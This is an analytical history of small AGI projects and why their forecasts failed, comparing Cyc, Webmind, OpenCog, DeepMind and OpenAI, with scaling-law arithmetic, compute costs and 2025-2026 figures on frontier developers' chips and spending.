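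When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, the company had no product, had raised more than $50 million and employed fewer than a hundred people. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Facebook offered more, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, an early investor, also tried to buy the company. He may have helped prompt Google's bid by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders.

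Selling to Google appealed to DeepMind's founders mainly because Google could pay for years of research without a product. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports Mallaby's view that Hassabis understood this when he sold. The founders also obtained a promise of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their work.

The money soon mattered. In a 2017 email, Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics chips from Google Brain, Google's other AI group, for AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The figure was a rival's guess, but DeepMind's accounts confirm the scale of its spending. The company lost £470 million in 2018 alone, about three times what Cyc had spent in four decades.

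### OpenAI's first budget

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, partly because its founders, who included Sutskever, Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, did not want Google to control AGI. Its start was as improvised as any of the earlier startups'. The later lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* made many of the founders' emails public. In one from November 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman apologises in advance for any bumpiness, since the job offers were the first the founders had made.

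Brockman and Altman planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless and told them to announce $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI released the emails to defend itself against Musk's suit, and it chose which ones to show. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The emails are still good evidence of what the founders expected, because the founders wrote them at the time and the two sides were not fighting over the technical estimates.

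In February 2016 Musk was surprised that researchers were taking so long to give machines concepts, which didn't "sound super hard" to him. Sutskever answered that several other problems stood in the way. AI was out of reach "because we lack key ideas," he wrote, and computers might also be too slow, though nobody could tell. He thought that top people produced the ideas and that large clusters of computers were less important. The Dartmouth proposers had believed much the same in 1955.

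### "Less than $10B in hardware"

Sutskever changed his mind within 16 months. OpenAI was then building a program to play the video game Dota 2, teaching a robot hand to manipulate objects, and making simulated creatures compete with one another. The Dota project needed far more compute than OpenAI had expected. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

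Sutskever thought the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger because engineers had learned to split one training run across many chips. Before that, a laboratory with many chips could run many experiments side by side but could not make a single large one finish sooner, so a university group with a few chips could compete with Google. With the new method, each chip processed some of the examples and then shared its corrections to the weights. Facebook had trained an image network in an hour on 256 chips, a job that took 29 hours on eight, so 32 times as many chips made the training 29 times as fast.

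In July he added that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If a run takes longer, he argued, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. He concluded that the size of a computer limits what its owners can discover, and compared this with physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. "All past failures may have been caused by computers being too slow for AGI," he wrote.

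His plan for OpenAI was still modest. He wanted to increase its graphics chips from 600 to 5,000, for at most $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Staff would grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially, but he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He also conceded that several key ideas were still missing, such as how a system can use one skill to learn another.

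These estimates of money were hundreds of times larger than Goertzel's, but the dates were just as optimistic.

| What OpenAI expected in mid-2017 | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat people at one-against-one Dota | July 2017 | Its program beat top professionals in August 2017 |
| A robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube, or does one of two similar tricks | December 2017 | The hand solved a cube in October 2019 |
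| Networks that trick images cannot fool | August 2017 | Still unsolved years later |
| Robotics "completely solved" | 2020 | Not close by then |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently wins programming contests | 2020 | Both came several years late |
| A chance that an overnight experiment produces AGI, given the right algorithm | From 2021 | None did |

Sutskever allowed two to four more years to find that algorithm, which put AGI between 2023 and 2025. The updates of June and July 2017 named competition between agents as a key path to AGI but barely mentioned learning from text, which later became OpenAI's main method.

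### A company inside a nonprofit

By OpenAI's account, its founders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. That summer they and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company. The talks failed in September because Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He then proposed that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI, and he left in February 2018. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would be too little: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

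OpenAI's solution, announced in March 2019, was a new company called OpenAI LP that could take investment and give staff shares. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. Altman later said the board could also cancel all the shares if safety required it. The company had about 100 employees, the upper end of what counts as a small team here. In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing.

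### Progress that money could buy

Investors could now have a reason to believe that more money would produce a better system. No earlier AGI founder had been able to give them one. OpenAI had calculated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had also begun training language models, starting with GPT-1. These used the transformer, a network design from Google that learns which earlier words matter most for the next one.

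In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published scaling laws for such models. They measured a model's error as its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that really came next. The loss followed a simple power law over many orders of magnitude. When compute was the only limit, the law was:

L = (C / 310,000,000)^(−0.05)

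One unit of C is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. For a model trained with 10 units, the formula gives a loss of 2.37, which is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among about 11 equally likely words. For 3,640 units, it gives 1.76, or about six equally likely words. OpenAI used 3,640 units to train GPT-3, which it published that May, and the curve it fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73 at that point. The match is slightly lucky, because GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture of text.

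Under this law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. The law also doesn't predict particular skills, so nobody could have used it to foresee that GPT-3 would translate or do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its prompt. A company that bought more compute could predict how far the loss would fall, but it was betting that useful abilities would follow.

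| System | Names on the paper | Training compute, in operations | Rough cost of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | $1,000 to buy the two cards |
| Google's transformer, 2017 | 8 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | $900 |
| DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 17 | 2 × 10²³ | $35 million |
| OpenAI's GPT-1, 2018 | 4 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | Under $10,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | 3 × 10²³ | $4 million to $5 million |

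The costs after 2012 are outsiders' estimates or simple calculations from rental prices, and they leave out salaries and failed experiments. They are only roughly comparable, which is why AlphaGo Zero looks more expensive than GPT-3 although it took less compute. Author lists also undercount the people involved, since they often omit the engineers who ran the computers. Even so, in 2018 four people could still train a leading language model for the price of a used car. Two years later, OpenAI used almost 4,000 times as much compute to train GPT-3.

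Kaplan's group had made one important mistake, about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of words or pieces of words in the training text. The group concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in March 2022 after training more than 400 models. They found that a model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute, with about 20 pieces of text per weight. Kaplan's group had not adjusted its training schedules to the amount of text, which made longer training look less useful than it was. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text, fewer than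 two per weight. Under the new rule, the same compute should have been used to train a model with about 51 billion weights on about a trillion pieces of text.

DeepMind tested the correction with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher but trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in a broad exam of school and professional subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. A good idea could still improve results as much as a great deal of extra hardware, but Hoffmann's group needed hundreds of training runs to find this one.

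### What the laboratories kept

Both laboratories kept the name AGI and the aim of a single system for many tasks, but not the hand-written knowledge of Cyc or the fixed set of cooperating parts in OpenCog. At the end of 2011 Legg predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that played Atari games, described pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato came about two years later than Legg had predicted and lacked the hearing he had expected.

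The Singularity Institute's worries persisted too. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. In 2017, he and researchers from both laboratories published a paper on learning from human preferences (listed in ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane*). A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each pair, and the program learned from those choices what to aim for. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. Developers later used the same method to train language models to follow instructions.

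The fear that one project might leave the rest of the world behind also shaped OpenAI's structure. When Sutskever and Brockman rejected Musk's terms in September 2017, they wrote that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" under either Hassabis or Musk. The following January Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Just under three years later, OpenAI's head of research, Dario Amodei, left with several colleagues to start a rival laboratory, Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety.

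## Why the forecasts were wrong: the cases compared

The table below includes DeepMind and OpenAI because they started out no bigger than Webmind and had the same goal as the earlier projects. For each forecast, it lists the condition the founders attached, the people and money they had, and what they built.

| Project | Forecast | Condition | People | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | An encoded encyclopedia by about 1995, then learning by reading | Ten years of funding, which it got | 50 to 200 staff at Cycorp | About $200 million | 30 million assertions and some business tools, but no learning by reading |
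| Soar | None on record | – | More than 100 researchers by 1996 | Research grants, many of them military | A working architecture and simulated pilots |
| Webmind | Real intelligence "just around the corner" in 1999 | None stated | 130 at its peak, 45 of them in AI research | Private investment for about three years | An engine too slow to teach |
| Novamente and OpenCog | Human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years | $3 million to $5 million a year, which never came | 3 full-time in 2007 | Contract work and small grants | Software for robots and virtual pets |
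| Adaptive AI and its successors | None in 2002; later, adult level in 18 to 24 months | About 50 more people | 12 in the latest team | $4 million for research in 2014, and product revenue | Call-centre software |
| Numenta | None on record | – | 20 in 2024 | $23.6 million by about 2017 | Anomaly detection, then a new prototype |
| Vicarious | None on record | – | Not published | $250 million | CAPTCHA solving and warehouse robots |
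| Singularity Institute | A target of 2010 | An early start | 4 full-time in 2011 | Donations | No AI, and a new mission |
| DeepMind | About 2030 | None | Under 100 in 2014 | Over $50 million before Google bought it | Programs that learned Atari games and Go |
| OpenAI | 2023 to 2025 | The right algorithm and up to $10 billion of hardware | 55 in 2017 | About $135 million in donations, then $1 billion from Microsoft | Large language models |

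Cyc and Webmind had money and time and still missed their dates. OpenAI's dates have passed too, though they may turn out to be only a few years off. The other projects are weaker evidence about forecasting, because their founders never got the funding they asked for, never named a year, or named one that has not arrived. But every project before DeepMind fell far short of its plan, for overlapping reasons.

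### How much a mind has to know

Most of the founders thought a small group could finish the hard part of building a mind. Lenat thought that part was writing down about a million concepts, while Newell, Hawkins and Voss thought it was finding a short list of mechanisms.

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his AI forecasts on the growth of computer power. In a 1998 exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that Newell, Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made a "giant mistake" by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He argued that most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge and trillions of operations a second to use it. People can explain why a patient might lie to a doctor, but not how they recognise a face, so nobody can type that skill into a computer.

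The Cyc plan relied on what people can report about their own thinking. Lenat and colleagues assumed in 1985 that introspection would settle ambiguities in the encyclopedia "instantaneously most of the time", and they left out perceptual knowledge, such as how to interpret a visual scene. A rough comparison shows how much they may have missed. Moravec put the brain's memory at about 10¹⁴ bytes, one for each connection between neurons. A million concepts, at a generous thousand bytes each, come to 10⁹ bytes, 100,000 times less. Both figures are guesses, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

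The founders who looked for a few mechanisms were closer to the truth. A programmer can write a transformer and its training procedure in a few hundred lines of code, and that one mechanism can learn grammar, chess openings and programming. But it can't do any of these things until training has set its weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Soar's learning mechanism was just as compact, but it could only store conclusions that Soar had reached from knowledge its programmers supplied.

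Goertzel and Yudkowsky did not make this mistake. Both expected a mind to need many interdependent parts, but their plans had other problems.

### Running a mind and training one

Several founders asked how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, answered by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye:

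1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer running at about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. But his forecast that cheap machines would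 reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s was good. In 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do about 8 × 10¹³ simple arithmetic operations a second.

A computer of that speed could run a large language model but not train one. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations:

3 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 95 years

Producing text with the finished GPT-3 takes far less computation than training it. Each of the model's 175 billion weights takes part in about two operations for every word or piece of a word, so each piece takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. The same computer could therefore produce almost 300 pieces a second if its memory kept up, much faster than anyone reads. Training GPT-3 took as much computation as producing about 900 billion pieces of text with it. GPT-3 was not a general intelligence, so a century is a low estimate for building one this way.

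Moravec did foresee that training a robot's programs would take more computing power than running them. He expected manufacturers to train the programs on supercomputers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the computer inside a robot, and then copy the results into every machine. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, such a supercomputer could train GPT-3 in about five weeks. But none existed in 1998. The largest computers then could do a few trillion instructions a second, cost tens of millions of dollars, and would have needed roughly 3,000 years.

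Founders who planned to teach a program like a child could reasonably argue that it would not need much computing power, but the plan required a program that learned as efficiently as a person, and nobody had one. A brain that does 10¹⁴ operations a second does about 6 × 10²² in its first 20 years, a fifth of the number used to train GPT-3. A program that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore be trained on a computer just fast enough to run it. But a child is born with a brain that evolution has already tuned, and the builders would have had to wait years to find out whether each version of their program worked.

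The neglect of training best explains the optimism of Voss, Yudkowsky and Legg. Voss thought the computers of 2002 were good enough, Yudkowsky planned to use a cluster of PCs, and Legg wrote in 2009 that computer power was unlikely to be the issue. The neglect of training doesn't explain the optimism about Cyc, where people were supposed to supply the knowledge that a neural network gets from training. Lenat's team mostly underestimated the labour required, though they also planned to consider parallel computers only if Cyc became too slow and better rules didn't help.

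Treating computing power as fixed was natural in 1985. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that when he first estimated the brain's speed in the early 1970s, AI researchers' computers had run at about a million operations a second for 20 years, and they stayed at that speed for another 15. He estimated the brain's speed at 10¹² operations a second, a hundredth of his later figure, and colleagues thought this absurdly pessimistic. He imagined connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in a project the size of the Apollo programme. Training GPT-3 on one machine running at a million operations a second would take about ten billion years.

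### Three-quarters of a mind

When Goertzel said in 2001 that Webmind was three-quarters finished, he was measuring progress by the parts completed. The month the company closed, he wrote in *Webmind* (2001) that his team had turned an incomplete theory into a detailed software design and had written a large amount of the code. This was real work, but it couldn't show how close the team was to building a working mind.

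If a design has ten modules and each must work with all the others, there are 45 pairs to test. A team that has finished four modules has built 40% of the parts but can test only six pairs, or 13%. It can't yet test anything that depends on all ten working together. Most of the difficulty therefore comes late, after the team has reported most of its progress. Webmind ran into the problem of its hundreds of interacting settings only when it joined up all the modules, a few months before the money ran out.

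The Singularity Institute's design had the same weakness on paper, since its early milestones called for separate components before a single combined thought. Cyc had a milder version of the problem. Its staff could count assertions from the first year, but the most important ability, learning by reading, was supposed to appear only after they had entered a huge number of them.

Soar is the clearest exception, because the whole architecture ran from the start and its builders tried it on one task after another. Numenta and Vicarious also had complete programs that worked on narrow problems, but they misjudged how far those programs would extend to new ones.

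Neural networks avoid this problem because a small one is already a complete system. GPT-1 cost under $10,000 in compute and did what GPT-3 later did, but less well, so OpenAI could check the design before paying for the large model. Goertzel had no comparable small version with which to check his design.

### Tests that could show failure early

Lenat's group did more than any of the other early founders to state in advance what would count as failure. Their 1985 article listed eight goals, each with a measure and a plan in case they missed it.

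| What Lenat's group planned to measure | What they would do if it went badly | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How often new articles forced additions to the formal language | Redesign the language | They moved to a new language |
| Whether they could encode one article of each of 400 types within a few years | Rethink the whole project | They stopped working through the encyclopedia |
| How many new common-sense entries each article needed | Give staff new tools and perhaps organise the knowledge differently | They lost the measure when they stopped encoding articles |
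| Whether other AI programs improved when connected to Cyc | Perhaps wait until Cyc was nearly full size | Few results that outsiders could check |

The first test worked as intended, because the team found a problem and fixed it. The next two depended on a list of articles, so they stopped being useful when the team decided the important knowledge was not in them. The last could not have shown failure early, since the team could always blame a poor result on Cyc still being too small.

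Most of the others had less evidence to judge by. Goertzel judged his design by whether it covered every topic in a cognitive science textbook. Numenta published scores, some on a test it had designed, but success at predicting taxi demand is weak evidence for a theory of the whole cortex. Laird admitted that Soar's developers tended to count a few successes as proof of an ability. Vicarious's program solved CAPTCHAs, a demanding public test, but one that measured only whether a program could read distorted letters.

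Researchers working on narrower problems could compare their programs on shared tests. Chess programs played one another and human champions. In the 1970s the American military research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition, in which programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones. These contests showed which methods were improving, though they couldn't measure general intelligence.

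### Products that paid the bills

Selling products took staff away from research at several of the companies. Voss said this happened to him twice, and Novamente built mainly the parts of its design that its customers would pay for. MIT Technology Review describes a commercial Cyc system for banks that flagged a possible case of insider trading after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc already contained the rule that people who sit together usually know each other. But for each customer, staff had to interview experts, read company documents and enter that knowledge into Cyc.

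This explanation doesn't fit Cyc's first ten years, when MCC paid for the research, or Soar and the Singularity Institute, which were funded by grants and donations. Vicarious is an ambiguous case. It turned to warehouse robots despite having $250 million, so its managers may have chosen a product because the research was not leading to general AI. Poor results and a lack of revenue make each other worse, and outsiders can't easily tell which came first.

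Hand-written rules had served Voss's customers better than a more general program would have. DeepMind's founders got around this conflict between serving customers and building general AI by selling the whole company to a buyer that could wait. OpenAI's language models later removed much of the conflict, because customers wanted the general system itself.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known general explanation for why designs like these lose comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because the price of computation kept falling. Researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same, and on a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve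 performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

Sutton's examples come from four fields. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning by self-play added. Speech recognition moved from knowledge of the vocal tract to statistics and then to deep learning. Vision programs stopped using hand-designed edges and shapes. In each case, Sutton says, building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for finding knowledge, which he identified as search and learning.

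This describes Cyc almost exactly, and much of CogPrime too. Moravec had made a related argument in 1998, that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Robin Hanson then asked him whether this meant the field should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Sutskever came fairly close to saying yes in his 2017 emails.

The lesson is less clear than its examples suggest. Sutton grants that vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in a picture. This builds in the human knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Built-in knowledge also let Vicarious's program learn letters from a few examples, while its rival needed millions. So the useful question is how much knowledge to build in, and what kind.

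Language models support Sutton's argument about computation, but they start by learning from an enormous quantity of human writing, and he wanted systems that "discover like we can" and do not merely contain what people have discovered. Lenat was right that a machine needs a vast stock of what people already know. Sutton's argument counts against Lenat's idea that people should select that knowledge and write it out in logic.

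His examples also come from fields with clear scores, and in chess and Go a program can generate as much practice as its computer allows. In 1985 nobody knew how a program could practise common sense or how to score it. Advice to bet on computation would have been correct but of little use to Lenat, because AlexNet was 27 years away. A researcher who followed it would have worked on speech or handwriting for most of a career.

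### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that this can delay progress by "casting successful ideas as failures". Neural networks, for example, need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which ordinary processors did slowly. Graphics chips did them quickly because they were designed for video games, which needed similar arithmetic.

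Some of the small projects' ideas may have been good but poorly suited to the hardware available. CogPrime's processes follow links from one scattered piece of memory to another, which graphics chips do poorly. Goertzel had thought a computer like the Connection Machine would suit his first design better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns of a similar problem today, since chips specialised for transformers may hold back other designs, such as programs that write text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time.

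One objection is that researchers help to design the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can write software for kinds of chip that are not yet common and so create a market for them. Google did something similar when it built chips for its own neural networks. A successful method attracts suitable hardware, so its later success is partly a result of its earlier success. But a method has to show some promise first, and it may need suitable hardware to do that.

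The history of symbolic AI in the 1980s is a stronger objection. Companies sold Lisp machines, which were designed for the language most symbolic AI was written in, and Lenat's team listed them among the things that made Cyc possible. The Connection Machine also came out of AI research, and Soar's developers tried it without success. Symbolic AI therefore had its own hardware for some years when neural networks had none. It lost that advantage partly because cheap general-purpose computers improved faster, but the special machines had not enabled Cyc to read or given Soar common sense.

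### The case for the founders

A defender of the small projects can argue that nobody tested their ideas with enough funding, so their failure doesn't show that the ideas were wrong. Cyc spent about $200 million over four decades, Vicarious raised $250 million, and Numenta had raised under $24 million by 2017. Together, that is less than DeepMind lost in 2018 alone. Goertzel asked for $25 million over five years and didn't get it.

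Neural networks also failed for decades by the standards that critics now apply to Cyc and OpenCog. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, and newspapers reported extravagant hopes for it. More than 50 years passed before AlexNet's breakthrough in 2012. In 1995, a fair comparison of the two traditions would have shown useful expert systems on one side and small networks that were hard to train on the other. That evidence would have seemed to justify ending all funding for neural networks. OpenCog's Atomspace may be at the same stage now, with a similar breakthrough still ahead.

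This is a good argument against saying that the designs could never have worked, but it doesn't justify the forecasts. Cyc got its decade of support, Webmind had money for three years, and Vicarious had ten times the sum that Goertzel requested. In an interview from his Novamente years, published as *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel himself said that most earlier AGI projects had failed because their basic ideas were wrong, not because of weak computers or a shortage of money. He may have been right, but the same explanation may apply to his own project, which he exempted.

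The comparison with neural networks also leaves out a trend that was visible well before 2012 and that Moravec described in 1998. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions a second, programs that read printed text used detectors designed by hand. Above 100 million instructions a second, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples, and soon the best ones learned everything that way. Speech recognition had followed a similar path. Moravec explained that larger programs have many parameters, which a learning program can adjust better than overworked programmers can. In 2001, Webmind's engineers were trying to set hundreds of parameters by hand.

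Better computers made learning programs more accurate year after year, and nobody could show a comparable trend for Cyc, Soar or Webmind. That was a reason to favor learning in 1998, although nobody could tell from it how far learning would go.

### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

Forecasts of human-level AI were poor outside these projects too. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Muehlhauser drew on a later, smaller version of the same collection. Armstrong and Sotala gave each prediction a single date, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Experts' dates were commonly 50 years apart. They found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

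The predictions clustered, with 34 of the 95 falling 16 to 25 years after they were made. The usual suspicion is that forecasters choose such dates because they are near enough to make the work sound important but too far away for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also gave a simpler reason for the predictions' poor quality. People become good at judgments when they make them repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and almost no AI forecaster gets that feedback.

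Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from amateurs, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and when Armstrong regrouped the predictions, they differed between groups.

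| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, as Armstrong said, and part of the difference must come from who joins which group. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to found a company to build it. The people with the most detailed plans were therefore also the most inclined to optimism before they started planning, so a founder's confidence adds little evidence beyond the plan itself.

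The collection is also a flawed guide to these cases because it reduces each forecast to one date. It records a survey of experts as a single median, so the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists counts as much as one writer's guess. It also omits conditions, such as Goertzel's about funding.

Still, a founder could have learned from this record of public predictions. Most of the dated forecasts in the table were for ten years or less, which was optimistic even by that standard. Legg's 2009 forecast was for 16 years ahead and Hassabis's 2010 forecast was for about 20, so they were typical of the record, and they now look the most reasonable. The record can't show that they were right for good reasons. Forecasts of AI will keep failing until one succeeds, so a long list of failures is better evidence of how confident a forecaster should be than of which year to choose.

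### Late in the ordinary way?

Large software projects tend to be late, and the founders may only have made the usual mistake. Psychologists use the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know similar work has overrun. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. People do better when they estimate somebody else's project, because they think about how long such projects usually take rather than the steps in the plan.

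In 1990 Lenat and colleagues argued that Cyc might finish in another five years, as originally scheduled, even though they had by then replaced much of the plan.

The error was unusually large. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in 2011 that 1,471 information-technology projects cost 27% more than planned on average. Those that went badly wrong, about one in six, cost three times their budget on average. Cyc took 2,000 person-years, about 6 to 13 times the early estimates of 150 to 350. If anything, this comparison understates the error, because a payroll system that costs three times its budget usually works in the end, while Cyc still did not learn by reading.

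Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is work that needs only time and money, from insight, which is work that needs an idea nobody has had yet. Managers can estimate grind fairly well if they are not too close to the project. Even video games, which involve a lot of invention, usually come out fairly close to their announced dates. Nobody can estimate insight this way, because there is no list of steps to add up. The founders treated AGI as mostly grind. Lenat said so when he claimed that the field already understood representation and inference well enough, and Goertzel divided the remaining work into several problems the size of a doctoral thesis.

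OpenAI's list from the summer of 2017 included both problems that existing methods could solve and problems that needed new ones. Winning at Dota took more compute than the researchers had planned, but they already had the methods and were only about a month late. No one knew how to make image networks that couldn't be tricked, and that goal was still out of reach years later.

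## Who can build a frontier model now

In 2017 Sutskever guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI, which was already more than any earlier founder in these cases had asked for. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic lost only $567 million that quarter on revenue of $17 billion, so a frontier developer doesn't have to lose as much as OpenAI, but it still has to raise a lot of money first. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company has raised $141 billion and promised roughly $800 billion to suppliers of compute.

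A project can be small in staff, money or compute. For the early founders these were nearly equivalent, because salaries were most of the cost. Salaries and overheads made up about 86% of Goertzel's 2010 budget. At a frontier laboratory compute is the largest cost, so a group with few people can now spend enormous sums on compute.

### About nine companies

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated how many chips the five biggest developers were using at the end of 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). It converts every kind of chip into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

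| Developer | Chips in use, December 2025 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

In 2017 OpenAI had 600 graphics chips. By the end of 2025 its computers drew 1.9 gigawatts, as much as about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $72 billion to build. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computers, mostly from large cloud companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected those companies' capital spending at $770 billion for 2026.

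Having many chips doesn't guarantee a leading model. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159, while those from three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, scored between 150 and 152. Adding SpaceXAI for its chips and DeepSeek for its record gives about nine companies at the frontier or within months of it, all with American or Chinese owners. The exact number depends on the cutoff, because the uncertainty in each score is about as large as the gap between the two groups.

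Their staffs are harder to count. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated annual revenue per employee at about $6.5 million for OpenAI and $14 million for Anthropic. Dividing each company's revenue in the first and second quarters by these figures gives 3,500 to 4,100 people at OpenAI and 1,300 to 3,300 at Anthropic. At that size, OpenAI's staff works more than Turing's 3,000 person-years each year, though only some employees at either company do research.

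### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known evidence that a smaller group can compete came from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, whose technical report gave an unusually exact training cost. The final training run used 2,048 chips for about two months, or 2.79 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report lists about 200 contributors, including people who labelled data and handled legal compliance.

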